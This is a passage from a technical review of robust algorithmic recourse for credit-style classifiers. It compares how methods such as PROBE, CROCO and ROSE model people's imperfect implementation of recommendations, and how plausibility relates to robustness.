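PROBE stops when the approximate rate Δ̃ is at most the target r, but the applicant cares about the true rate Δ. Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, point out that Δ can exceed r whenever the approximation is too low, as it is for the bank that approves only a band of profiles. They also object that PROBE works only with Gaussian noise, which is true of the closed formula but not of the sampling version.

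Their method, CROCO (Cost-efficient Robust Counterfactuals), replaces the estimate with an upper bound on the true rate. It uses the model's approval probability, written q here, and a threshold t, usually 0.5, above which the model approves. The soft invalidation rate is the average probability that the model assigns to refusal after the deviation:

Θ(x') = E[1 − q(x' + ε)].

A gradient search can reduce the soft rate because the estimate of that rate from sampled deviations changes smoothly with x', whereas the share of sampled deviations that end in refusal changes in jumps. Two standard inequalities connect the soft rate to the true rate.

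Markov's inequality concerns a quantity that is never negative. The probability that it reaches some level a is at most its average divided by a. The refusal probability 1 − q is never negative, and the model refuses an implemented profile exactly when 1 − q is at least 1 − t. Therefore

Δ(x') ≤ Θ(x') / (1 − t).

With t = 0.5, the true invalidation rate is at most twice the soft rate.

The soft rate is an average over infinitely many deviations, so CROCO estimates it from K random ones. Call the sample average Θ̃. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray when every value lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by more than m is at most exp(−2m²K). Putting the two inequalities together,

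Δ(x') ≤ (Θ̃(x') + m) / (1 − t)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−2m²K). Neither step assumes that the noise is Gaussian or that the model is close to linear.

CROCO then minimises an objective like PROBE's, with this bound in place of Δ̃. It searches until the model classifies x' favourably and the bound is below the target.

### What the bound can certify

Guyomard and colleagues use K = 500 and m = 0.1. With t = 0.5, the bound becomes 0.2 + 2Θ̃ and holds with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Since Θ̃ cannot be negative, the bound with these settings cannot certify an invalidation rate below 20 per cent for any profile. But the experiments include targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent.

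Certifying a 5 per cent limit requires Θ̃ + m to be at most 0.025. If m is 0.025, Θ̃ has to be zero, and 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 5,500 samples. If m is 0.0125, Θ̃ can be as high as 0.0125, but the same confidence takes about 22,000 samples. CROCO evaluates the model on every sample at each step of the search.

Markov's inequality makes the bound loose, even with unlimited samples. Suppose the model gives an approval probability of 0.8 to every profile the person might reach. It approves all of them, so the true invalidation rate is zero, but the soft rate is 0.2 and the bound with 500 samples is 60 per cent.

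The bound therefore depends on how confident the model is as well as on where its boundary lies. Suppose two banks both approve applicants with u above 1. At the first, the approval probability is the logistic function of u − 1, and at the second it is the logistic function of 10(u − 1), which rises much more steeply. For a target of 35 per cent, CROCO's bound requires the applicant to reach about u = 3.55 at the first bank and u = 1.5 at the second. Yet the two banks make identical decisions, and u = 1.12 would meet the target at both. PROBE's formula divides the score by its gradient, so rescaling the score does not change the result.

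Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the profile was fixed before the sampling, whereas CROCO uses the samples to choose the profile. If the search keeps the same 500 deviations throughout, it can choose a profile that happens to do well on those deviations. If it draws new ones at each step, it stops the first time the estimate is low enough, and over many steps an estimate may be low by chance. The error probability is at most 0.005 per cent for one fixed profile, but over 1,000 steps with fresh samples this limit rises to about 4.5 per cent. Guyomard and colleagues call the bound "almost-sure", but even for a single fixed profile it holds only with high probability.

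A bank could avoid both problems by testing the final recommendation on fresh deviations and counting the refusals. Counting needs no gradient, so the bank would not need Markov's inequality. If the true refusal rate were 5 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no refusals in 135 independent trials would be below 0.1 per cent. One test with 135 approvals and no refusals would therefore certify a rate below 5 per cent at the same confidence for which CROCO needs at least 5,500 samples. A profile would need a true rate far below 5 per cent to pass the test reliably, and a bank that allowed a few refusals would need more trials.

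### CROCO against PROBE

Guyomard and colleagues compared the two methods on the three datasets that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, with neural networks and changes to numerical features only. For each method and dataset, they generated 500 recommendations at every combination of four noise levels (σ² from 0.005 to 0.02) and seven targets (5 to 35 per cent).

On Give Me Some Credit, CROCO's recommendations were closer to the person and less likely to fail at every noise level. The same was true on COMPAS, except at the lowest noise level, where CROCO's lower invalidation rates came with larger changes. On Adult, PROBE was unstable and sometimes exceeded its target. Guyomard and colleagues suspect this is because the search could not change Adult's categorical features.

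They also plotted the invalidation rate of each recommendation against its target. PROBE's rates were often above the target, while CROCO's were typically lower. This is consistent with the averages in PROBE's original experiments, because an average below 35 per cent can include many people whose own rate is higher. PROBE is meant to limit the risk for each applicant, so the individual rates are a more relevant test than the average. The true rates never exceeded CROCO's bound, which is unsurprising because the bound is so loose.

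Xuan and colleagues independently compare PROBE and CROCO, using a neural network for each dataset, σ² = 0.01, a target of 35 per cent for PROBE, and Guyomard and colleagues' sampling settings for CROCO.

| Data | Method | People with recourse | Invalidation rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | PROBE | 100% | 24% | 1.38 |
| German Credit | CROCO | 49% | 6% | 1.37 |
| Adult | PROBE | 99% | 35% | 12.24 |
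| Adult | CROCO | 99% | 9% | 0.25 |
| COMPAS | PROBE | 100% | 33% | 0.53 |
| COMPAS | CROCO | 100% | 10% | 0.41 |

CROCO's recommendations failed much less often than PROBE's on all three datasets and had a lower cost on Adult and COMPAS. However, PROBE's cost on Adult is more than eight times the 1.43 in its original tests. On German Credit, CROCO found no recommendation for about half the applicants, and its averages cover only those who received one, who may have been the easier cases. At that rate, about 130 of the dataset's 257 refused applicants would have received no recommendation from CROCO, while PROBE would have given each of them one with a known risk of failure.

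## Which deviations are plausible

Any guarantee against imperfect implementation depends on how people are assumed to deviate from the recommendation. The income example has so far assumed noise centred on the recommended profile and equal in size in every direction. Suppose the bank recommends u = 1.5, v = 0, which means income and savings of 1.06 each. Under four different assumptions used in the literature, the chance that the model refuses someone who follows this advice ranges from under 1 per cent to nearly 13 per cent.

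### Four descriptions of the same shortfall

Spherical Gaussian noise, which Pawelczyk and colleagues use in their experiments, has only one parameter, σ. Under this noise, a shortfall in income does not change the probability of a shortfall in savings. With σ = 0.3, the recommendation fails 4.8 per cent of the time.

Ranges set by hand can differ between features and can extend further in one direction than the other. In the house price data of Virgolin and Fracaros, the crime rate can end up 5 per cent above its target but only 1 per cent below. They suggest that clinicians could set the range for blood pressure from experience or the medical literature, since dehydration lowers it and anti-inflammatory drugs raise it. Suppose a loan officer thinks that applicants come within 0.2 of their target income, because an employment contract fixes their income, but may miss their savings target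 by 0.6 in either direction. The possible profiles fill a rectangle, and the model rejects only those near its lowest corner, at u = 0.93. If every profile in the rectangle is equally likely, the recommendation fails 0.9 per cent of the time.

A causal model links the deviations in income and savings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that if income raises savings, the two should usually fall short together, and one should less often fall while the other rises. Suppose, as before, that each unit of income adds 0.8 units to savings. If income and the other influences on savings each have a Gaussian disturbance of 0.3, the recommendation fails 12.6 per cent of the time.

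Xuan and colleagues take Gaussian noise and give more weight to deviations that end where data are dense, without using hand-set ranges or a causal model. This weighting raises the failure rate from 4.8 to 7.2 per cent.

| Description of the deviations | What someone must supply | Chance of refusal at u = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical Gaussian | one noise size | 4.8% |
| Ranges set by hand | a lower and an upper limit for each feature | 0.9% |
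| Causal model | the effect of each feature on the others, and a noise size | 12.6% |
| Density-weighted | past data, a density estimate and a noise size | 7.2% |

Part of the spread comes from the size of the deviations. In the causal version, savings have a standard deviation of 0.38 instead of 0.3 because errors in income carry over to savings.

The percentages for the ranges and the causal model also depend on how probable each deviation is, which a worst-case method does not need to assume. Xuan and colleagues describe Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and Virgolin and Fracaros as treating every deviation within the set as equally probable. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assign no probabilities, and Virgolin and Fracaros draw deviations from either uniform or normal distributions in their experiments. A method that requires the recommendation to survive every deviation would reject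 it under the hand-set ranges, even though refusal is least likely there, because one corner of the rectangle lies below the approval line. The same method would accept the recommendation under a causal set of radius 0.3, whose worst case is u = 1.06.

### Multiplying the noise by the density

Write z = x' + ε for the implemented profile. Xuan and colleagues define its distribution as

p(z) = c · N(z; x', σ²I) · K(z).

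N is the Gaussian density around the recommended profile x', K is an estimate of the density of the data, and the constant c makes the total probability 1. They call this "plausible noise". A profile is likely under this distribution if it is both close to x' and common in the data. The person in their toy example is well off, so slips that leave them with less of both are more likely than slips that leave them with more.

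The noise is therefore not centred on x'. Let g be the gradient of log K at x', which points towards denser data and is large where the density changes quickly. Close to x', log K(x' + ε) is roughly log K(x') + g · ε. Multiplying the Gaussian by the density then gives a result proportional to

exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ²) + g · ε),

and completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on σ²g instead of zero. For small σ, the average person ends up σ²g away from the recommendation.

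In the income example the population is Gaussian, so the shift can be calculated exactly. At u = 1.5 the gradient along u is −1.5/1.8 = −0.83, and the approximation gives a shift of −0.075. The exact shift is −0.071, so the average implemented profile is at u = 1.43. The spread along u barely changes, from 0.300 to 0.293, so almost all of the rise in the rate from 4.8 to 7.2 per cent comes from the shift in the centre. Bringing the rate down to 5 per cent takes a recommendation at u = 1.56 instead of 1.49.

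The centre's shift grows with σ² while the spread grows with σ, so larger noise is also more lopsided. Doubling σ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the shift from 0.07 to 0.25.

The direction of the pull depends on where most people are. The bank in the example refuses the average person, so the weighting pulls applicants back. Suppose another bank approves everyone above u = −1, which is 77 per cent of people, and recommends u = −0.5. The margin is still 0.5 and the rate under Gaussian noise is still 4.8 per cent, but the density-weighted rate is 3.7 per cent because density now rises as u moves further into the approved region. Under the weighting, people tend to undershoot at the strict bank and overshoot at the lenient one, although neither recommendation is harder to follow precisely than the other.

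### Noise that builds up over several steps

Noise of a fixed size treats a raise of $500 and a raise of $50,000 as equally uncertain, an assumption that Xuan and colleagues reject. They also argue that people carry out recourse as a series of actions, each of which can go slightly wrong. Their model of accumulated noise starts with z₀ = x, the person's present profile, and treats each action aᵢ as follows:

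1. The person sets out from wherever they actually are, so the intended next profile is sᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ.
2. They land at zᵢ, drawn from density-weighted noise around sᵢ.
3. The variance of that noise is σᵢ² = σ² · ‖aᵢ‖/η, where η is the size of a standard action. An action twice as large has twice the variance.

To estimate the invalidation rate for a list of actions, Xuan and colleagues simulate the whole process many times and subtract the share of approved end points from 1. (Their printed pseudocode omits the subtraction and returns the success rate.)

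Without density weighting, the variances add up to σ²L/η, where L is the total length of the actions. Splitting the same change into smaller steps doesn't change this total. The typical deviation grows with the square root of the length, so a raise 100 times as large has a typical deviation 10 times as large.

The model can give different failure probabilities to two people who receive the same recommendation. Suppose there is no density weighting, and the noise is set so that an applicant who goes from u = 0 to u = 1.5 accumulates a standard deviation of 0.3. This applicant fails 4.8 per cent of the time. Someone who starts at u = 0.7 has about half as far to go, accumulates a standard deviation of 0.22, and fails 1.1 per cent of the time.

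With density weighting, the order of the steps matters too. Suppose the applicant at zero raises income to 1.06 first. High income with average savings is an unusual combination, so the weighting shifts the applicant towards lower income and higher savings before the next step. Adding 1.06 to savings then leaves them, on average, with an income of 0.94 and savings of 1.10. Raising savings first reverses these two figures. The bank in the example weighs the two features equally, so its refusal rate is 6.4 per cent either way, but a bank that gave income more weight would refuse more applicants who raised income first.

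In a synthetic example by Xuan and colleagues, one step of recourse fails 3 per cent of the time, and a two-step route twice as long fails 12 per cent of the time. The longer path also bends towards a nearby cluster of data. This follows from the formula, in which the pull towards dense data grows in proportion to the path's length, faster than the spread does.

The model assumes that people never correct themselves. Someone who falls short on one step adds the next action to the wrong starting point and carries the error to the end. Virgolin and Fracaros assume instead that people keep track of the features they are changing, since otherwise they would not know when to stop. An applicant told to save £10,000 can see the balance and keep saving, so errors need not accumulate. The model may better fit a health measure that the person rarely checks.

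### ROSE: learning a sequence of steps

Each landing point depends only on where the person was and what they did next, not on how they got there. This is the Markov property, and it allows Xuan and colleagues to treat recourse as a Markov decision process, the standard model for making a series of decisions with uncertain results. Their method, ROSE (Robust Sequential recourse), has these components:

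- A state is a complete profile, and the process starts at the person's own.
- An action changes one feature.
- The transition determines where the action leads. In one version, ROSE-one, each action works exactly, and the method considers noise only around the final profile. In the other, ROSE-mul, each action lands at a random point drawn from density-weighted noise.
- The reward is 100 × (1 − invalidation rate) if the model approves the new profile and its invalidation rate is below a limit, which the experiments set at 25 per cent. Otherwise the reward is the model's approval probability, which is at most 1.
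- A discount multiplies future rewards by 0.99 per step, which favours routes with fewer steps.

The reward drops abruptly at the limit. An approved profile that fails 24 per cent of the time earns 76 points, and one that fails 26 per cent of the time earns less than 1. The small reward guides the search while it is still far from any qualifying profile.

ROSE then learns a policy, a rule that picks the next action for any state. It uses proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the policy in small steps towards actions that brought more reward than expected. One small neural network chooses the actions and another estimates the expected reward. Training takes half an hour per dataset for ROSE-one and an hour for ROSE-mul, after which each recommendation takes less than a second.

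A policy covers every state, so a bank could consult it again after a slip and give the person a new next step. The experiments instead measure how often a fixed list of actions fails when the person follows it without new advice.

### How ROSE performed

Xuan and colleagues compared PROBE and CROCO as part of a larger test of ROSE against seven other methods on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, using a neural network with 50 hidden units for each dataset. Four of the methods ignore noise: the method of Wachter and colleagues, Growing Spheres (a random search), DiCE, and FASTAR, which also learns sequences of actions. The other three, CoGS, PROBE and CROCO, account for noise. Features range from 0 to 1. One-off noise has variance σ² = 0.01, and accumulated noise gains 0.0005 of variance for every 0.025 of distance.

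Each cell of the table gives the average invalidation rate under Gaussian, density-weighted and accumulated noise, in that order.

| Method | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 50%, 79%, 75% | 50%, 75%, 68% | 47%, 79%, 67% |
| PROBE | 24%, 66%, 70% | 35%, 37%, 47% | 33%, 73%, 65% |
| CROCO | 6%, 16%, 25% | 9%, 54%, 26% | 10%, 12%, 5% |
| ROSE-one | 14%, 22%, 28% | 5%, 19%, 11% | 10%, 11%, 1% |
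| ROSE-mul | 6%, 10%, 23% | 8%, 26%, 4% | 9%, 10%, 1% |

When Xuan and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with density-weighted noise of the same σ², PROBE's rate rose from 24 to 66 per cent on German Credit and from 33 to 73 per cent on COMPAS, but hardly changed on Adult.

The size of the jump also depends on the classifier. With logistic regression, PROBE's rate rose from 31 to 76 per cent on Adult but fell slightly on COMPAS, from 34 to 32. Logistic regression has a straight decision boundary, and Gaussian noise centred on an approved profile can never cross a straight boundary more than half the time. To produce the 76 per cent on Adult, the density weighting must have moved most of the implemented profiles in the same direction, to the refused side.

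ROSE had the lowest density-weighted and accumulated rates on every dataset. Its advantage over CROCO under density-weighted noise was statistically significant on German Credit and Adult but not on COMPAS. It also changed one or two features on average, while CROCO changed 4 to 20. ROSE's average distance was 0.54 on German Credit, about 0.2 on Adult and 0.04 on COMPAS.

The test conditions favour ROSE, however. Xuan and colleagues tuned it against density-weighted noise and PROBE and CROCO against Gaussian noise, so the comparison shows that a method does better when it is tuned for the noise used in the test. The comparison provides no evidence about which noise people produce.

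On German Credit, ROSE also failed to find a recommendation for many refused applicants. ROSE-one found one for 82 per cent of them and ROSE-mul for 71 per cent. The invalidation rates cover only the people who received a recommendation. Multiplying the share who receive a recommendation by the share of recommendations that stay valid under density-weighted noise gives 64 per cent for both versions of ROSE, compared with 41 per cent for CROCO and 34 per cent for PROBE. DiCE, which does not aim at robustness, reaches 74 per cent because it found a recommendation for everyone and only 26 per cent of its recommendations failed. However, its recommendations had about twice the distance, 1.12, and changed nearly eight features.

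The settings of ROSE-mul involve the same trade-off. Quadrupling the standard action size η makes the method allow for less noise. On German Credit, this let it make recommendations to 81 per cent of applicants, but 33 per cent of those recommendations failed under accumulated noise.

Accumulated noise matches the one-off noise only for a recommendation 0.5 away. For a COMPAS recommendation 0.04 away, its standard deviation is about 0.03 instead of 0.1, so ROSE's failure rate of 1 per cent reflects very small noise as well as good recommendations. ROSE's reported failure rate of about 10 per cent under one-off Gaussian noise is surprisingly low. If a refused person is 0.04 from the recommended profile, the decision boundary is at most that far from the profile, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cross a straight boundary at least 34 per cent of the time. The network may refuse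 only small pockets of profiles near these people, or the distance and the noise may be measured on different scales.

Xuan and colleagues also treated every feature as changeable in these experiments, although they acknowledged that people cannot change some, such as sex. ROSE can exclude changes to such features, but its one-feature recommendations might then involve more features.

### Differences between people and one person's slips

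The argument for density weighting is that an implemented profile belongs to a real person, so it should look like a real person's profile. This is a good reason to rule out impossible profiles, but not to treat one possible profile as twice as likely as another because twice as many people have it. Doing so assumes that differences between people indicate how one person strays from a plan.

Errors in following a recommendation can have the opposite correlation to the one in the population. In the income example, people with higher incomes have more savings. But an applicant who pays for a training course out of savings may overshoot on income and fall short on savings as a result. Suppose errors in income and savings each have a standard deviation of 0.3. If their correlation is 0.8, as in the population, the recommendation at u = 1.5 fails 10.7 per cent of the time. If it is −0.8, the recommendation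 fails about once in 10,000 attempts. A dataset with one record per applicant is equally consistent with either error correlation.

Density weighting does not reproduce the population's pattern very closely either. In the example, the resulting errors in income and savings have a correlation of only 0.16, because the noise is small compared with the differences between people. The weighting mainly moves the centre of the error distribution.

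When a recommendation is unusual, density-weighted noise moves the average outcome far from it. For example, the nearest approved profile for the applicant with high income and low savings has an income of 1.71 and savings of −0.29. The average person who aims for this profile ends up with an income of 1.36 and savings of −0.02, a distance of 0.44, or about one and a half times σ. The model therefore predicts that someone whose savings are now a full standard deviation below average will save more and earn less than the bank asked. This could happen because rare combinations may be hard to sustain. But a profile can also be rare because few people have tried to reach it, or because most people with that income have had longer to save.

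The estimate of the density affects the prediction too. Kernel density estimation, the method that Xuan and colleagues use in their toy example, depends on the width h of the bump around each past case. If a single case x₀ dominates the estimate near x', the density-weighted noise is centred on

(h²x' + σ²x₀)/(h² + σ²).

When h = σ, this is halfway between the recommendation and that case. So for a recommendation far from any data, the analyst's choice of bump width determines how far the person is predicted to stray. Adding more refused applicants to the dataset would also change the prediction, even if nobody behaved differently.

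The formula is exactly right in one situation, where a bank draws a person at random from the population and records their profile with Gaussian measurement error. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the true profile is then the Gaussian around the recorded one, multiplied by the population density and normalised. For example, a very high recorded income is more likely to be an overstatement than an understatement. Density weighting therefore suits errors in the bank's records of where people start. This argument does not apply to someone deliberately working towards a target, because they are not a random draw from the population and the bank already knows where they began.

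### Evidence on how people carry out recourse

Direct evidence could settle much of this, but there is very little. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Face of Noisy Human Responses*, write that recent studies suggest people often implement recourse in a "noisy and inconsistent manner". The full paper on PROBE supports this with one citation, to work by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) on designing machine-learning rules that people cannot manipulate. Xuan and colleagues cite the same work, along with a 1991 paper on how the accuracy of instructions affects behaviour and a 2013 paper on patients not taking medication as prescribed. These sources make it reasonable to expect that people will deviate, and perhaps that they will deviate more over time, but they do not establish the shape of the deviations in income, debt or savings. Missed doses, for example,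 are mostly errors in one direction.

User studies of recourse have mostly measured people's opinions of recommendations, not how they carry them out. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally perceive counterfactual explanations as more actionable than lists of important features, prefer personalised plans to generic ones, and are more satisfied when they can state their preferences. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) states that its tool measures perceived actionability and that the study did not investigate whether people can understand and carry out the advice. In the internship experiment by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, each course added exactly one star, so a plan could be poor, but nothing could go wrong in carrying it out.

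None of this work compares the profile a real applicant was told to reach with the one they actually reached. Researchers who model noisy implementation chose their noise distributions and parameter values, such as σ² = 0.01, without such data.

Lenders could collect these data from people who apply again. At u = 1.5 in the income example, Gaussian noise predicts an average error of zero along u, and density-weighted noise predicts −0.071 with a standard deviation of 0.29. With about 150 returning applicants, the two predictions would be three standard errors apart. The data would have their own bias, because people who know they have fallen short may not reapply.

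They might also reveal deviations that fit none of the four descriptions. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that actions such as getting a degree can take years, and that their effects may change as the world does. Accumulated noise depends on the size of a change, which is a poor guide to how long the change takes. Moving money between accounts takes a day however large the sum, while adding two years to a credit history takes two years. Over that time, prices and wages may change for everyone, so the deviations of different applicants would be related. A density estimate from past applications would also be out of date.

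### When nobody knows the causal model

Xuan and colleagues reply to these objections by conceding that a causal model would describe linked deviations better, but they say an exact one is often impossible to obtain and setting ranges by hand for every feature is impractical. Density weighting needs only the data the bank already has. Virgolin and Fracaros likewise assume independent features for lack of causal models.

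The reply is right that density weighting doesn't need a causal model, but it therefore lacks the information such a model would provide. A correlation of 0.8 between income and savings could arise because higher income increases savings, because savings help people earn more, or because both rise with age. These explanations imply different deviations. If higher income increases savings, losing a job reduces both, but an unexpected medical bill reduces only savings. Density weighting cannot distinguish these two events because it uses the correlation without its cause.

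The reply is weaker against hand-set ranges. Experts need to consider only the features that a recommendation involves and those likely to change on their own, and they can set ranges that scale with the target. Some of Virgolin and Fracaros's ranges are percentages, so the allowance for a savings target of £50,000 is 100 times that for a target of £500. Xuan and colleagues overlook this when they write that earlier methods add deviations of the same size to every recommendation.

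Neither spherical Gaussian noise nor density weighting has behavioural support, which is a reason to test a recommendation against several descriptions of the deviations rather than to prefer the Gaussian. In the income example, keeping the chance of refusal at 5 per cent requires u = 1.49 under Gaussian noise, 1.56 under density-weighted noise and 1.72 under the causal version. An applicant starting from zero who wants protection against all three has to go about 15 per cent further than one who assumes Gaussian noise.

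## Whether one requirement secures the other

Whichever description of the deviations is right, an applicant needs some margin beyond the approval line. Realistic profiles do not always have this margin, so a density threshold is not enough to provide it, as four possible recommendations to the average applicant in the income example show. The deviations are Gaussian with σ = 0.3. The fourth column gives the share of the population whose profiles are rarer than the recommended one, so a median density threshold requires at least 50 per cent.

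| Recommendation (u, v) | Income, savings | Distance | People with a rarer profile | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0) | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.01 | 75% | 49% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12, 0.00 | 2.12 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.06, 1.06 | 1.50 | 54% | 4.8% |
| (1.01, 1.5) | 1.77, −0.35 | 1.81 | 0.3% | 49% |

The profile (1.01, 0) is common, but almost half the people who aim for it are refused. Someone who aims for (1.5, 1.5), with a very high income and average savings, will probably get the loan, although hardly anyone has that profile. The profile (1.5, 0) meets both requirements and (1.01, 1.5) meets neither. All four combinations are possible because refusal depends only on u, while density depends mostly on v. Weighting the deviations by density raises the two refusal rates to 55 and 7.2 per cent, but they still don't depend on v.

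Whether a robust method returns a plausible profile depends on where the applicant starts. With a 5 per cent limit on the chance of refusal, the average applicant gets (1.49, 0), which passes the median threshold. The applicant with high income and low savings, who starts at (0, 1.41), gets (1.49, 1.41), and only 0.4 per cent of people have a rarer profile.

### When no profile meets both

The two requirements can also be incompatible. If the recommended profile must reach the median density of the population, u cannot exceed 1.58, where the chance of refusal is 2.7 per cent. A bank that promises a chance of at most 1 per cent has to recommend u = 1.70 or more, where the density is below the median, at most 45 per cent of the peak, so no profile meets both requirements. A method that turns the requirements into penalties would still return a profile, so the bank has to check the final result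 against each requirement.

This conflict depends on whose density sets the threshold. Approved applicants are further out than the population as a whole, and their median density is only about 30 per cent of the peak. If that is the threshold, u can reach 2.07, where the chance of refusal is 0.02 per cent, well below the 1 per cent target. If people are less precise, with σ = 0.5, the lowest possible chance of refusal under the same threshold is 1.6 per cent, so the conflict returns.

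Density does provide a margin when a gap separates the two groups. Suppose people who repay cluster around u = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, people who default cluster around u = 0, and the approval line is at u = 1.5. The nearest profile that reaches the repayers' median density is at u = 2.41. An applicant who aims for it fails about once in 800 attempts, even though the bank required only a realistic profile. The groups in credit data usually overlap much more than this.

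### Density and failure in the ROSE experiments

The experiments by Xuan and colleagues allow a check on real data, because they report both the density of each method's recommendations and how often they fail. Density is given as the natural logarithm of the estimated density under the target class, so a difference of 1 means a factor of 2.7. These are the averages for German Credit, with failure measured under density-weighted noise.

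| Method | Log density | Failure rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-one | 5.21 | 22% | 0.54 |
| ROSE-mul | 4.14 | 10% | 0.54 |
| CoGS | 2.58 | 44% | 0.50 |
| FASTAR | 0.34 | 54% | 0.43 |
| CROCO | 0.24 | 16% | 1.37 |
| PROBE | −2.64 | 66% | 1.38 |
| Growing Spheres | −3.09 | 77% | 1.10 |
| DiCE | −8.42 | 26% | 1.12 |
| Wachter and colleagues | −10.31 | 79% | 0.46 |

The typical CoGS recommendation is about 60,000 times as dense as the typical DiCE recommendation, but it fails far more often. Distance from the applicant is only part of the reason, because Growing Spheres moved people as far as DiCE did and failed three times as often. The failure rate seems to depend on how far past the boundary a recommendation goes. Under plain Gaussian noise, DiCE failed 23 per cent of the time, Growing Spheres 43 per cent and CoGS 39 per cent, while a profile right on a straight boundary would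 fail half the time. Denser recommendations also failed more often on COMPAS, where PROBE's had a log density of 1.66 and failed 73 per cent of the time, while DiCE's had a log density of −4.49 and failed 21 per cent.

Density and survival tend to go together across the nine methods. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, is 0.67 on German Credit, 0.59 on Adult and 0.77 on COMPAS. Much of this correlation comes from ROSE, which does well on both measures. Without its two versions, the correlations fall to 0.46, 0.13 and 0.54.

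To explain ROSE's high densities, Xuan and colleagues "anticipate" that a search for recourse that withstands density-weighted noise will explore dense regions, because deviations from a profile in a dense region also tend to stay near real data. The best evidence for this is a comparison with FASTAR, the sequential method that ignores noise. ROSE-one's log density was higher by 4.9 on German Credit, 6.1 on Adult and 6.4 on COMPAS.

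However, Xuan and colleagues did not train a version of ROSE on plain Gaussian noise, so the comparison cannot show whether the density weighting made the difference. Any margin might have had a similar effect, since density under the target class often rises as a profile moves away from the boundary. They also observed more generally that methods built for robustness find denser profiles than methods that ignore noise, but on both German Credit and Adult, FASTAR's recommendations were denser than those of two of the three rival robust methods.

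A variation on the income example shows why the effect is not guaranteed. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income above 1, whatever their savings, and the average applicant wants a 5 per cent chance of refusal. Under Gaussian noise, the nearest suitable profile has an income of 1.49 and unchanged savings. Density-weighted noise pulls people with this unusual combination back towards a lower income, so the nearest suitable profile has an income of 1.72 and savings of 0.27. The extra savings make the profile more common, as Xuan and colleagues expect, but the extra income makes it rarer. Its density is 4.3 per cent of the peak, compared with 4.5 per cent under Gaussian noise.

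### Similar advice for similar applicants

Some researchers do report that plausible recommendations are more robust, but they don't measure whether a recommendation still works when it is implemented imperfectly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) worry that two applicants with nearly the same finances might get very different advice, such as a small rise in income for one and a large rise for the other, which they consider unfair. They measure instability as the expected distance between the recommendation for a person and the recommendation for a slightly altered version of that person.

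For a linear classifier and the closest counterfactual, they derive the expected squared distance exactly. If the alteration is Gaussian with covariance Σ and the weight vector w has length 1, it equals

trace(Σ) − wᵀΣw.

The trace is the total variance of the alteration, and the second term is its variance along w. Changes along w don't move the closest counterfactual, because it always lies on the boundary, however far away the person starts. Changes perpendicular to w move it by the same amount. With unit variance in each of d features, the instability is d − 1, so it grows with the number of features.

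Artelt and colleagues then compared closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, computed with Artelt and Hammer's density constraint, on three datasets and three types of classifier. Plausible counterfactuals were more stable in all nine cases. On the Wine dataset with softmax regression, the median sum of absolute differences fell from 10.16 to 1.87. On the other two datasets the improvement was much smaller, for example from 24.04 to 22.48 on breast cancer data with the same classifier.

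Advice can be almost perfectly stable and still fail half the time. In the income example, take applicants near u = 0, v = 1.41 and alter them with a standard deviation of 0.3. The closest recommendations have an instability of 0.09. With the median density threshold, practically all of these applicants receive the same recommendation, u = 1, v = 0.41, so the instability is close to zero. But that profile is on the approval line, so an applicant who aims for it has a 50 per cent chance of refusal. The experiment by Artelt and colleagues alters the applicant and then computes a new recommendation, so it does not test what happens when someone carries out the original one imperfectly.

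Other work links density and robustness by definition. According to Xuan and colleagues, Raman, Magazzeni and Shah (2023) define a robust counterfactual as one that lies in a dense region, which is what most researchers call plausibility. Every dense profile is robust under that definition, but this does not show whether the profile withstands deviations. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists plausibility and robustness as separate goals, but its definition of robustness combines small perturbations with updates to the model.

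### When the bank replaces its model

Model-change robustness, the requirement that the recommended profile stay approved after the bank retrains or replaces its model, has a formal version that resembles worst-case recourse, with a set of models in place of a set of deviations:

minimise d(x, x') subject to h_θ'(x') = 1 for every θ' with ‖θ' − θ‖ ≤ κ.

Here θ is the list of the current model's parameters, θ' is a possible new list, and κ limits how much the parameters can change. The profile x' stays fixed.

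Suppose each weight and the threshold of a linear model can change by up to κ. The score at x' can then fall by up to κ(1 + Σ|x'ᵢ|), so the margin needed to withstand these changes depends on the size of the features at x', whereas the margin for worst-case deviations depends on the weights. In the income example with κ = 0.05, the average applicant needs to reach u = 1.13. Every permitted model approves that profile, but an applicant who aims for it and deviates from it with σ = 0.3 still has a 33 per cent chance of refusal under the current model.

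A recommendation can withstand retraining without being plausible. ROAR, a method designed by Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), looks for a profile that stays valid under the worst small change to the decision boundary. For non-linear models, it first approximates the boundary with a linear one. Jiang, Lan and colleagues, in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, tested ROAR on 50 refused people from each of four datasets. On average, between 96 and 99 per cent of its recommendations were still valid after retraining, but their average Local Outlier Factor was between 1.57 and 4.22, so many were outliers.

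Jiang and colleagues propose PROPLACE, which aims for both properties:

1. Find the training cases closest to the applicant that every permitted model approves.
2. Restrict the search to the region spanned by those cases and the applicant's own profile. This region, their convex hull, contains every weighted average of the points.
3. Search this region as Maragno and colleagues search for a profile that survives every deviation, but in each round add the least favourable permitted model to the list of constraints instead of the worst deviation.

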